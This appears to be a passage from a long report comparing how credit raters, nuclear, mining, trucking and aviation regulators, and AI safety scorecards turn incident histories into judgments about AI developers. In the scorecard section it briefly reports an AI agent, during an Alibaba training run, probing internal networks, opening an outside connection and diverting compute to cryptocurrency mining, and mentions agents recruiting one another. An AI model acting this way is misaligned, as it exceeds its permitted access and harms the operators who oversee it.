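Caplan is still right about whom to trust after an incident. The borrower who fell from 780 has a better score than the one who fell from 680, and the developer with one lapse in 21 releases is far safer than the one with five in six. An observer who looks only at how far a developer's reputation dropped may therefore avoid the more reliable company.

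FICO scores don't reflect why somebody paid late, such as whether they lost a job or forgot. FICO has millions of files, so it can observe how late payers behave on average, and that average is accurate enough for a bank making thousands of loans. A hospital with a single AI supplier has more reason to find out why an incident happened.

### How long lenders punish governments

A government that defaults is harder to sue than a company, and nobody can liquidate it, so lenders have to rely more on its reputation. Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza tested how long a default damages that reputation in *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (2009). They looked at how much higher emerging-market governments' interest rates were than the US government's. In the first year after a default, this gap was about 4 percentage points wider than the countries' other circumstances would predict, and in the second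 year it was about 2.5 points wider. After that they found no reliable difference.

A country that has shed part of its debt can more easily pay the rest, which may be why lenders seem to forget defaults so quickly. Borensztein and Panizza also found that defaults are particularly bad for the careers of those in charge, with governing parties losing votes and finance ministers losing their jobs. If the people who made the decision have gone, the default is weaker evidence about what the country will do next. Similarly, a breach under a former chief executive is weaker evidence about what an AI developer will do next.

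The penalty for defaulting can also look brief when harsh defaults, which lenders remember for longer, are averaged with mild ones. Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch, in *Sovereign Defaults: The Price of Haircuts* (2013), calculated how much investors lost in 180 restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. Governments that imposed larger losses paid more to borrow afterwards and took longer to return to the bond market. An increase of 22 percentage points in investors' losses was associated with interest rates about 1.5 points higher in the first year and still about 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth.

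This seems to conflict with the American insurance rule that counts only part of a large workplace claim. But the size of a workplace claim can depend on things the employer doesn't control, such as how many children the injured worker has, while a government has a good deal of control over how much it offers its creditors. A larger loss may show that the government was less willing to pay, although it may also mean that the country was poorer. Investors who expect to lose more in the next default will also charge higher interest, even if they don't think another default has become more likely.

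For AI developers, the size of a lapse should count when somebody chose it. Releasing a model that lies far more than the company's own limit allows is stronger evidence of bad character than releasing one just over the limit.

Moody's has also studied whether governments default again. The Global Treasurer reports that 37% of 30 sovereign debt exchanges since 1997, or 11 of them, led to further defaults. That is close to the rate of more than one in three for companies, but the two rates may differ, because with so small a sample the true rate for governments could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 56%.

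### Stable ratings and timely ones

Rating agencies deliberately react slowly to news. Many investors have rules that make them sell a bond when its rating falls below a certain grade, and selling and buying back costs money, so they want a rating to change only when the change is likely to last. In *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*, Richard Cantor and Christopher Mann, both of Moody's, compared the agency's ratings with ratings inferred from bond prices. The inferred ratings gave better warning of defaults in the near future, but they changed far more often, and many of the changes soon reversed.

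Rating agencies can be embarrassingly slow to downgrade a company. The main agencies rated the energy company Enron as investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Investors who relied on the rating learned almost nothing from it beyond what newspapers had already reported.

A hospital has the same difficulty if it plans to cancel a contract when the chance of a lapse exceeds 25%. Suppose its estimates over four quarters are 22%, 27%, 23% and 26%. It would cancel, return and cancel again within a year, mostly because of noise. If it instead canceled above 30% and returned only below 20%, it would keep the contract all year. But it would also keep the contract if the risk rose to 29% and stayed there.

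The estimate itself doesn't need to be stable. The hospital can update its forecast the day after an incident and still wait for a larger change before it acts. S&P did this publicly with Nvidia, warning investors at once that the risk had increased but keeping the rating at AA until it knew more. An assessor who has just read an allegation against a developer could similarly publish a new probability, say what evidence is due soon, and set a date for deciding how to respond.

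### When the company pays for its own rating

S&P discloses that it is normally paid by the companies and governments whose debt it rates, or by the banks that sell the debt. An agency may therefore lose a customer by giving a harsh rating. Agencies separate the staff who decide ratings from those who deal with customers, and US law prohibits agencies from letting sales considerations influence a rating.

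The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in November 2022 that S&P had failed to keep its commercial staff separate from its ratings analysts. In 2017 an issuer had hired S&P to rate a bond backed by large home loans. S&P had given the issuer preliminary feedback that contained a calculation mistake. When the analysts' work pointed to a different result, commercial staff pressed them to rate the bond in line with the preliminary feedback. S&P agreed to pay $20 million without admitting or denying the findings.

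One bond is an isolated episode by S&P's own standard. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, provides broader evidence. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P still charged investors for most corporate ratings until 1974. In between, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since S&P might previously have been too harsh, but the timing strongly suggests that who paid affected the ratings.

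The compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose would have the same weakness, because the developer would choose and pay the reviewer. Developers can also withhold access, which evaluators such as METR depend on. An evaluator that has informally told a developer to expect a good result may find it awkward to publish a bad one, as S&P's commercial staff did. It would help if evaluators published the terms of their access and recorded and explained any change between their draft and final conclusions.

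### With twenty developers instead of thousands

Rating agencies can learn from their mistakes because they have so many cases with an agreed outcome. S&P counted 153 corporate defaults in 2023 and 145 in 2024, and it could compare each with its earlier rating. With so few AI developers, even a large effect of past lapses would be hard to see. Suppose ten developers with a past lapse and ten without had yearly chances of a new lapse equal to S&P's default rates for 2023, 15.1% and 3.7%. After one year, there would be nearly a one-in-three chance that the developers with a past lapse had no more new lapses than the others, and an honest observer could then conclude that track records don't matter.

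It is also harder to tell whether an AI developer has broken a commitment than whether a borrower has defaulted. Lenders can argue about whether an exchange was a default, but they know what the borrower owed and when. In most of the disputes over safety frameworks, the two sides disagree about what the developer had promised. A written test like S&P's for distressed exchanges would settle some of those disputes, if assessors agreed on it before they knew whom it would favor.

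An AI assessor would most like to copy how S&P marks governance, but that part of S&P's method has the least evidence behind it. The score of 89.4% is for whole ratings, which depend heavily on debts and earnings, so it doesn't show that the governance marks predict anything. S&P expected its 2024 governance criteria to change the ratings of fewer than 1% of the companies they covered, so even a serious flaw in how it counts infractions would hardly affect that score. An AI assessor who used the same approach would be relying on the governance marks for most of the forecast.

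## How safety regulators turn incident histories into judgments

Safety regulators rely on a company's infractions much more than credit raters do. They use violations and accidents to decide which companies to inspect, fine or shut down, and they usually publish the rule they use to tell an isolated lapse from a pattern. Four American agencies, which oversee nuclear plants, mines, trucking companies and aviation, have written very different rules.

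### Colors and columns for nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a color to each failing its inspectors find at a nuclear plant and to each performance indicator, a figure that the plant's operator reports every quarter, such as the number of unplanned changes in power. Green means very low safety significance, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. A table called the Action Matrix then places the plant in one of five columns based on its colors. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the version in force since May.

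| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Greens, or Whites that the operator found itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Any other Whites | Checks the operator's account of the cause |
| 3 | One Yellow | Inspects how far the problem extends and whether the plant's safety culture contributed |
| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Inspects widely, assesses the safety culture and holds the operator to written commitments |
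| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Orders the plant to shut down |

The NRC reserves Column 5 for operators it no longer trusts to run a plant safely, such as those that keep failing to fix significant problems the agency has already raised. It doesn't move a plant there automatically, however many findings the plant has.

Until 2023, each finding counted for at least four quarters. Now it counts until inspectors are satisfied that the operator has dealt with the cause, whether that takes three months or three years. A plant in Column 4 must also carry out its written commitments before it can leave, and the NRC can continue extra oversight for two years afterwards. This approach suits AI developers better than a fixed look-back window, under which an incident counts for the same length of time whether the company repaired the fault within a week or never repaired it. Under the NRC's rule,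 the incident would still have counted against OpenAI after its failed fix in July.

Several of the NRC's smaller rules deal with problems that also trouble AI assessors:

- If a finding and a performance indicator have the same underlying cause, the NRC generally counts only one of them.
- A finding still counts while the operator appeals against it.
- If two Yellows overlapped in the same quarter, the plant goes into Column 4 even if the operator fixed one before the NRC had settled the color of the other.
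- The NRC can leave out an old design error that doesn't reflect how the operator works now.

The NRC uses a separate enforcement process for violations that are willful, obstruct the regulator or do actual harm, because it does not think a color rating describes them adequately. An operator that falsified the records of an unimportant valve could therefore have both a Green finding and a serious enforcement case. An AI assessor who uses a rate model for accidents and a type model for choices divides incidents in much the same way.

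### Davis-Besse had nothing but Greens

The colors were introduced in April 2000 and soon failed a severe test. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a thin steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, kept the water in. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

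Davis-Besse had received only Green ratings until then, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The NRC had also consistently considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer under the previous system, including in years when the corrosion was probably spreading.

There had been many warning signs. Unexplained leakage of cooling water had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, even after a repair in 1999. Workers cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before, 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid in 2000, but the inspector did not remember seeing them.

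None of these signs crossed a threshold. The NRC's limit for unexplained leakage was one gallon a minute, and the crack beside the hole probably leaked 0.025 gallons a minute. According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy later acknowledged that the signs "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised".

The good ratings also made the corrosion harder to find. The NRC's regional office was short of staff and sent people to plants with known problems, while plants with good records got fewer inspections and less discussion in review meetings. From 2000, inspection reports left out anything the agency considered minor, and the lack of findings then looked like more good performance. Problems at an AI developer could be missed in the same way if outside evaluators test it less often because they trust it.

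An all-Green record was weak evidence even without that problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of plants have a serious hidden fault, that these plants get all Greens 90% of the time, and that sound plants get them 98% of the time. An all-Green record then lowers the chance of a serious hidden fault only from 5% to 4.6%.

Other plants provided a much better warning. By late 2001, all six other reactors built by the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect them by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, and the two sides agreed on mid-February. GAO found that the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, although nobody could get that proof while the reactor was running. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted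 another two to 13 months.

The NRC objected that GAO's draft did not give "a balanced perspective" on the agency's actions (NRC, 2004). NRC officials also pointed out that they had taken enforcement action in 1999 over weaknesses in the plant's program for controlling boric acid corrosion. This partly defends the inspectors, but it makes the ratings look worse, because the agency had already caught the operator in a failure with the same cause. The lessons-learned task force described in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC had failed to combine the information it had.

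### Whether small failures should add up

After Davis-Besse, the NRC began to group minor findings more systematically by cause. Inspectors tag a finding with a contributing cause, such as human performance. Under the current rules, 20 findings with that tag in 12 months count as a "theme", as do 12 findings about how the plant identifies and resolves problems. The NRC reviews these counts twice a year, and a theme that persists for three reviews in a row becomes a formal issue. A single finding can count as a theme if the operator has discouraged staff from raising safety concerns and this affected more than one person.

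The agency has moved the other way on Whites. Until 2015, two Whites in the same area of safety put a plant in Column 3. The NRC then raised the threshold to three. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners agreed in January 2026 to stop adding Whites together. A plant can now have any number of them and stay in Column 2.

In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), NRC staff argued for the change on the grounds that each White has low significance and should get its own proportionate response. They also noted that since 2015 no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating Whites. They admitted that a plant with persistent problems might now stay in Column 2 too long. One NRC commissioner warned that the agency must understand the combined effect of all its changes before making more.

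The staff's historical argument is weak, because the NRC had made Column 3 harder to reach in 2015. NRC's *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (2023) identified two sites that would have entered it under the old rule, and both stood out for their number of human-performance findings. It also describes a plant that had three Whites within four years and then a Yellow, all in the same area. But the old rule also produced false alarms. Duane Arnold and Point Beach entered Column 3 in 2013, showed no significant weakness in safety culture, and had not gone beyond Column 2 since.

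A rough calculation shows why repeated Whites can matter. The staff counted 84 findings worse than Green in the ten years to 2024, or roughly 0.09 per reactor per year across about 95 reactors. If every reactor were equally well run and findings were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one reactor in the country had three or more in a given four-year period, but only about a 1% chance that one had three in the same one of the seven safety areas. The true chance of three in one area is higher, since some areas produce more findings than others and the 84 leaves out performance indicators. Even so, three in one area probably share a cause. A White may therefore be useful evidence about the people running the plant even if it adds little to the current risk of an accident.

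The exemption for White findings that operators identify themselves, which took effect at the same time, is easier to defend because it rewards operators for looking for problems and the NRC still checks the repair. A forecaster should still count these lapses. NRC staff estimated that about 20% of past White findings would have qualified for the exemption, and they expected arguments over who had found a problem first.

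### When violations at a mine become a pattern

Under a 1977 law, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) can penalize repeated violations harshly by declaring that a mine has a "pattern of violations". Further serious violations then lead to orders closing the affected areas, and the mine remains subject to such orders until it has a clean inspection, according to ISHN's *MSHA takes steps to overhaul broken pattern of violations program*. Only violations that MSHA calls "significant and substantial" count, meaning those reasonably likely to cause a reasonably serious injury or illness.

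For decades the power went largely unused. According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears appeals against MSHA, MSHA had no scoring model for finding such mines until mid-2007, after three mining disasters in early 2006.

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had issued 515 citations and orders there in 2009. Of these, 48 ordered miners out of part of the mine because of serious violations that the operator knew about or should have known about. The mine received such orders at nearly 19 times the national rate. Yet MSHA had never declared a pattern of violations there. It sent a warning in late 2007, but the operator avoided a declaration by temporarily reducing its violations. In 2009, a computer error kept the mine off the list for another warning.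 MSHA's rules at the time also counted only violations that had become final, so an operator could delay a declaration by contesting its citations. In September 2010, the Labor Department's inspector general reported that MSHA had never successfully used its power to declare a pattern in 32 years.

MSHA announced new screening criteria the same month. Its head, Joseph Main, said they would focus on mines with "chronic failures to maintain safe working conditions", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Outlines Pattern of Violations Fix* (2010). The criteria, which the Department of Labor published, looked at the latest 12 months. As well as meeting other thresholds, a mine had to have one of two kinds of repetition:

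- at least five significant and substantial violations of the same standard
- at least two that resulted from an "unwarrantable failure" to comply, meaning conduct worse than ordinary negligence

Five repeats of the same fault suggest a shared cause. Two repeats are enough when the operator has little excuse, because a careful operator would rarely have even one. An AI assessor could sensibly copy both rules, but it would have to change the numbers for companies that release a few models a year.

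MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013) replaced the old regulation, which the agency said had not achieved what Congress intended. MSHA no longer has to send a warning first or wait until violations become final. It reviews every mine at least once a year, and officials then look for mitigating circumstances, according to MSHA's *Pattern Of Violations (POV) Procedures Summary* (2021). The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also lets MSHA consider a mine's injury record and the enforcement measures it has already tried there.

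Because MSHA counts contested violations, it will sometimes rely on one that a judge later throws out. But waiting for final rulings would give the cleanest record to whoever can afford the longest appeals. AI assessors have no rulings to wait for yet, and they can avoid both mistakes by weighting disputed breaches as in the sample ledger.

It is also hard to end the penalty through a clean inspection. A mine that still averaged three significant and substantial violations per full inspection would pass by luck only about 5% of the time. A brief improvement like the one at Upper Big Branch would therefore be less likely to end the penalty, whether it came from real effort, good behavior for the inspectors or regression to the mean.

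### Scoring a small trucking company

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees hundreds of thousands of trucking companies and can investigate only a small share of them each year. It chooses which ones to investigate using a formula, the Safety Measurement System, which relies largely on roadside inspections.

The long-standing formula gives each violation a severity weight from 1 to 10, and adds 2 if the inspector took the truck or driver off the road. It multiplies the result by a time weight, which is 3 for violations in the past six months, 2 for those six to twelve months old, and 1 for those one to two years old. Older violations don't count. For vehicle maintenance, the agency divides the sum of these products by the sum of the time weights of all the company's relevant inspections, so a clean inspection lowers the score. For unsafe driving, it divides by fleet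 size and mileage instead.

This invented company has had five vehicle inspections in two years. The most recent found a badly worn tire, which has a severity of 8, plus 2 because the inspector took the truck off the road.

| Inspection | Time weight | Severity | Time weight × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months ago | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 months ago | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 months ago | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 months ago | 1 | 0 | 0 |
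| 20 months ago | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 30 |

The score is 30/10, or 3.0, and it would have been zero without the tire. If the inspector had found the same tire in the oldest inspection instead, the score would have been 1.0. A company with 100 inspections spread over time in the same way, and one equally bad and recent tire, would score 30/200, or 0.15. It would need 20 such tires to match the small company.

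FMCSA has two partial safeguards. It ranks a company on vehicle maintenance only after at least five relevant inspections, and it compares the company with others that have had a similar number. A general carrier may face intervention if it ranks at or above the 80th percentile, according to an FMCSA handout, while the threshold for passenger carriers is the 65th. But ranking small companies against each other doesn't make their scores more reliable, so their ranks mostly depend on which ones happened to have a bad inspection.

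Partial pooling would do more. Suppose the average company scores 0.5, and FMCSA adds 40 units of inspection weight at that average to every company's record. The small company's score becomes (20 + 30)/(40 + 10), or 1.0, and the large company's becomes (20 + 30)/(40 + 200), or 0.21. The small company still looks worse than average, but its score is now twice the average instead of six times.

In 2014, GAO found that most carriers had too few inspections for FMCSA to compare them reliably. For nearly 600 of the roughly 750 safety rules it examined, fewer than 1% of carriers had broken the rule, so there was little evidence linking most of the rules to an individual company's crashes. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, accepted the system's general approach in 2017 but criticized how FMCSA had chosen many of its details. They recommended item response theory, a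 method used in educational testing to estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers to questions of varying difficulty. FMCSA would use it to estimate how safely a company operates from the violations that inspectors did and did not find.

FMCSA withdrew an earlier set of changes so it could test a new statistical model, according to Safe Home Alabama's *FMCSA Outlines New Data Model to be Tested in September*. It later decided against the model, which was based on item response theory, and proposed a simpler revision in February 2023. The main changes include simpler severity weights, more emphasis on recent violations and a smoother way of comparing companies of different sizes (FMCSA, 2024).

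Under FMCSA's *CSA Prioritization Approved Changes Guide*, each violation will have a severity of 1 or 2. According to the insurance broker Cottingham & Butler, violations get a 2 if they take a vehicle or driver off the road or disqualify the driver. FMCSA's *Approved Changes to SMS Methodology* also sorts more than 2,000 violation codes into about 100 groups, so that several citations for one problem at one inspection are no longer counted separately. FMCSA's analysis found that whether an inspector identifies a safety problem matters more than how many ways the inspector documents it.

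With the new weights, the small company's tire would score 0.6 and the large company's 0.03. The small company's score is still 20 times as high. The revision makes the severity scale less arbitrary, but one violation can still dominate a short record.

The change has been slow. FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* still included the overhaul. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), revised in June, still used the old name for the safety categories in its title.

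### Honest mistakes and Boeing's missing bolts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives more weight to why someone broke a rule than to how many violations they have. Under the compliance program it began in 2015, a pilot or company that breaks a rule through a simple mistake, a flawed procedure or a lack of understanding usually gets training or help with the procedure instead of a penalty. The FAA reserves enforcement mainly for people who act intentionally or recklessly, who can't or won't comply, or who don't make the corrections they agreed to.

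The FAA also rewards pilots and others who report their own mistakes. Someone who sends a report to a NASA-run program within ten days of an inadvertent violation can avoid the penalty, even if the FAA later finds that the violation occurred. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or anyone whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

The FAA's treatment of Boeing shows what it does when it stops giving a company the benefit of the doubt. Minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 took off on January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. Later that month it barred Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production, which held output at 38 a month, and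 in February it gave the company 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality control. It didn't raise the production limit until October 2025, when it allowed 42 a month.

The FAA would probably have been gentler with a manufacturer that had a better record than Boeing. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. When the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, announced closer oversight in January 2024, he also cited several production problems at the company in recent years.

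Whether the crashes and the missing bolts belong to one pattern depends on what is being forecast. Flight-control software that could act on a single faulty sensor contributed to both crashes, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about that software. The door panel failed because of poor factory work and missing paperwork, so the bolts are weak evidence about Boeing's honesty with regulators. Someone forecasting whether Boeing will put its schedule ahead of its checks could count all three events together, but only with evidence that schedule pressure contributed to each.

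The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported on the door panel in June 2025. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision. It also faulted the FAA for not making sure that Boeing had fixed repeated failures in its process for removing parts. It recommended that the FAA keep audit and enforcement records for more than five years. A regulator that forgives honest mistakes needs older records to notice when a company keeps making the same one.

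### The four systems compared

| | Nuclear plants | Mines | Trucking | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Four colors for safety significance | Counts violations likely to cause serious injury, and treats inexcusable ones more harshly | Weights from 1 to 10, due to become 1 or 2 | Depends on the risk and on whether the act was a mistake, reckless or deliberate |
| Exposure | No rate, but every plant gets basic inspections | Some criteria use violations per inspection hour | Divides by inspections, or by fleet size and mileage | No fixed formula |
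| Look-back window | Until the operator passes a follow-up inspection | 12 months | 24 months, with the latest six counting three times as much as the oldest 12 | No general limit, but five years for the self-reporting program |
| Repetition | Two Yellows lead to the same column as one Red, and Whites don't add up | Five violations of one standard, or two inexcusable ones, among other criteria (2010) | Each violation generally raises the score | Failing to complete a correction leads to enforcement |
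| Single grave failure | One Red leads to Column 4, and the NRC can order a shutdown | MSHA can order miners out if danger is imminent | Inspectors can take a truck or driver off the road | The FAA can ground aircraft |

All four agencies can act on a single grave failure without first establishing a pattern. Most of the rules that allow this address present danger, regardless of what the failure reveals about the company. A worn tire can justify stopping a truck today without justifying a low opinion of its owner. Similarly, a hospital might disconnect an AI model within the hour and still renew its contract with the developer. Few of these ideas appear in AI law so far, though New York does impose higher fines for repeat violations.

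### Whether the histories predict anything

The NRC has tested its counts of minor findings more than once, with conflicting results. A 2014 review found no correlation between a plant's formal issues and its column in the Action Matrix. At the time, a formal issue required only four findings with the same detailed cause. A 2020 review, done after the NRC had raised its thresholds, found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have led to a serious accident. The higher thresholds may have removed false alarms, though the reviews also covered different years and addressed slightly different questions.

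Doubling a small risk still leaves a small risk. If 10% of plants with a theme get worse in a year, compared with 5% of plants without one (invented figures), nine out of ten warnings based on a theme will be false that year. That error rate is acceptable if a warning only leads to another inspection, but not if it leads the NRC to close the plant.

The counts also depend on how the agency screens findings. The number of Green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, and NRC staff attributed this largely to a change in how inspectors screened them. A forecaster who didn't know about the change would have thought the industry had become much safer. AI incident counts can mislead in the same way when screening practices change.

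Evidence on what happens after a regulator intervenes is limited. The NRC has fully assessed the safety culture of five Column 4 plants since 2006, and none had returned to Column 3 or 4 by 2023. That is encouraging, but with only five plants the true relapse rate could still be as high as 45%. Two other plants were in Column 3 with formal issues in 2008, and inspectors accepted the operators' own accounts of the causes and decided against a separate assessment. Both were back in Column 3 in 2010, and by 2011 one was in Column 4 and the other was under the special process for troubled plants that have shut down.

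The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, used about 150 indicators, such as death rates and staff surveys, to score each hospital trust's risk and decide which to inspect first. In *Intelligent Monitoring?* (2017), Alex Griffiths and colleagues compared the scores of 103 trusts with the ratings that inspectors then gave them. The scores did not predict the ratings, or even reliably separate the trusts rated well from those rated badly. The inspectors' ratings also involve judgment, so some may have been wrong, but the scores still failed at their purpose of guiding the inspectors.

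In later work, Griffiths and Meghan Leaver found that patients' online comments, combined into one score, did help to predict inspection results. Patients see problems that never enter an official record, much as customers and staff may see an AI developer's lapses before any assessor does. The hospital scores also show that adding indicators doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. Before relying on the total from a long scorecard, an assessor should check whether AI developers with bad scores go on to have more lapses.

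## Combining the evidence into one assessment

Several organizations combine evidence about AI developers into a single score. Their scorecards are useful collections of facts, but each score depends on what the organization set out to measure and how it combined the evidence. Those choices may not suit a hospital or regulator that wants to predict what a developer will do next.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

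The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is one of the broadest scorecards. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided how much each one counted. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall score, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

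The table compares the results with the December edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Grade in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D- |
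| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | | F |

The scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI dropped a grade when its score fell by 0.03, while xAI dropped one when its score fell by 0.52.

Anthropic's steady score is surprising because in February 2026, between the two editions, the company dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. There may be good reasons for the rise, since the reviewers also credited Anthropic with detailed risk thresholds and outside reviews of its risk reports, and the panel had gained a member. But the grades alone don't show that the company withdrew its most demanding promise.

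The summer edition added an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies responded to them. During a training run at Alibaba, an agent probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. A firewall detected this before the research team did, and reviewers credited Alibaba with handling it properly. DeepSeek left a database of users' chats open to anyone on the internet. The database was closed within about half an hour of a warning from outside researchers, but the company never replied to them. The incidents also include cyberattacks on DeepSeek and Mistral, which are weaker evidence about the companies' conduct because the companies were the victims.

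The new indicator belongs to the current harms domain. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades in that domain rose by a step, and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. xAI's Grok had produced sexualized images of real people, including children, on a huge scale. But xAI already had an F in the domain, so its grade couldn't fall. Most of xAI's overall decline came from governance and information sharing.

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced that summer. In early December the institute still listed the summer edition as its current one, so no later edition shows how far those incidents moved the grades.

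If a reviewer weighted all nine indicators in the current harms domain equally, the incident indicator would make up one fifty-fourth of the overall score, and falling from an A to an F on it would lower a company's overall score by about 0.07. If the reviewers instead lowered OpenAI's grade for the whole domain from a C to an F because of the Hugging Face intrusion, its overall score would fall by about 0.33, to 1.95. The same incident could therefore have a trivial or serious effect on the score, depending on weights that each reviewer chooses privately.

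Some indicators also have little to do with whether a developer keeps its word, such as whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence or answered the institute's own survey. Axios notes that several reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. That may explain why no company scored above a C+, but strict reviewers can still rank companies fairly. Mistral objects to the ranking itself, telling Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls.

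Another new index has a similar name but measures something different. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, scores how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A model can do well on that test even if its developer regularly breaks promises.

### SaferAI's ratings of written frameworks

The nonprofit SaferAI rates only what developers have written in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a published weight, and the four groups of criteria (risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance) count equally. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". The researchers published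 their reasoning for all 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best provision any of the 12 companies had written on each criterion would score 51%.

These scores rate what companies promise to do. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing the results. Stelling and colleagues take each framework at face value, and they acknowledge that this may overrate a company that writes detailed commitments and ignores them. The version of Anthropic's policy they rated still included the promise to pause, which Anthropic later dropped. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

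The two scorecards rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead, 21% to 20%, while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm could occur and how the company will monitor its models after release, whereas broader assessments also count things such as safety research.

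An assessor can use SaferAI's ratings to see which developers have made promises specific enough to break, but the ratings don't help much in estimating whether a developer will keep them.

### Expert discretion or published weights

Publishing the weights lets anyone check how much a ranking depends on them. SaferAI's four groups count for 25% each. Anthropic scores 49% on governance and OpenAI 35%, but OpenAI has the higher average on the other three. If governance counted for less than about 19%, and the others shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first instead of Anthropic. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence made such checks easier for an earlier scorecard on AI companies' safety policies by publishing a spreadsheet in which readers could change the scores and see the effect.

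Nobody can do this within the Future of Life Institute's domains, because the reviewers' individual grades are confidential. The report does show that reviewers disagreed about companies with little public evidence on whistleblowing. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. A written rule for missing evidence would have made the reviewers treat it consistently.

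The case for discretion is that nobody can list every important kind of failure in advance. A scorecard designed in May 2026 would probably not have had a line for agents that recruit one another through a message exchange. Under fixed equal weights, an incident that changed how experts saw a company might move its score by less than a tenth of a point, whereas a reviewer with discretion can fail the company. Published weights also make a scorecard easier to game. A company could raise its SaferAI score substantially by copying its rivals' best paragraphs, without changing its practices.

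Published weights also reflect someone's judgment. SaferAI's researchers set theirs according to how important they thought each criterion was, but they had to apply the same weights to all 12 companies, and readers can see them.

It is probably best to publish the weights, calculate the score, and then let the assessor adjust it for a stated reason. If the assessor records both the calculated and adjusted scores, later events will show whether the adjustments improved the forecasts. An assessor who adjusts scores mostly for companies they like should notice this after a few years.

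### One developer from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the developer that supplies its AI will keep the next promise that is expensive to keep. The developer and all the numbers are invented. The calculation uses the type model, which divides developers into reliable and opportunistic types.

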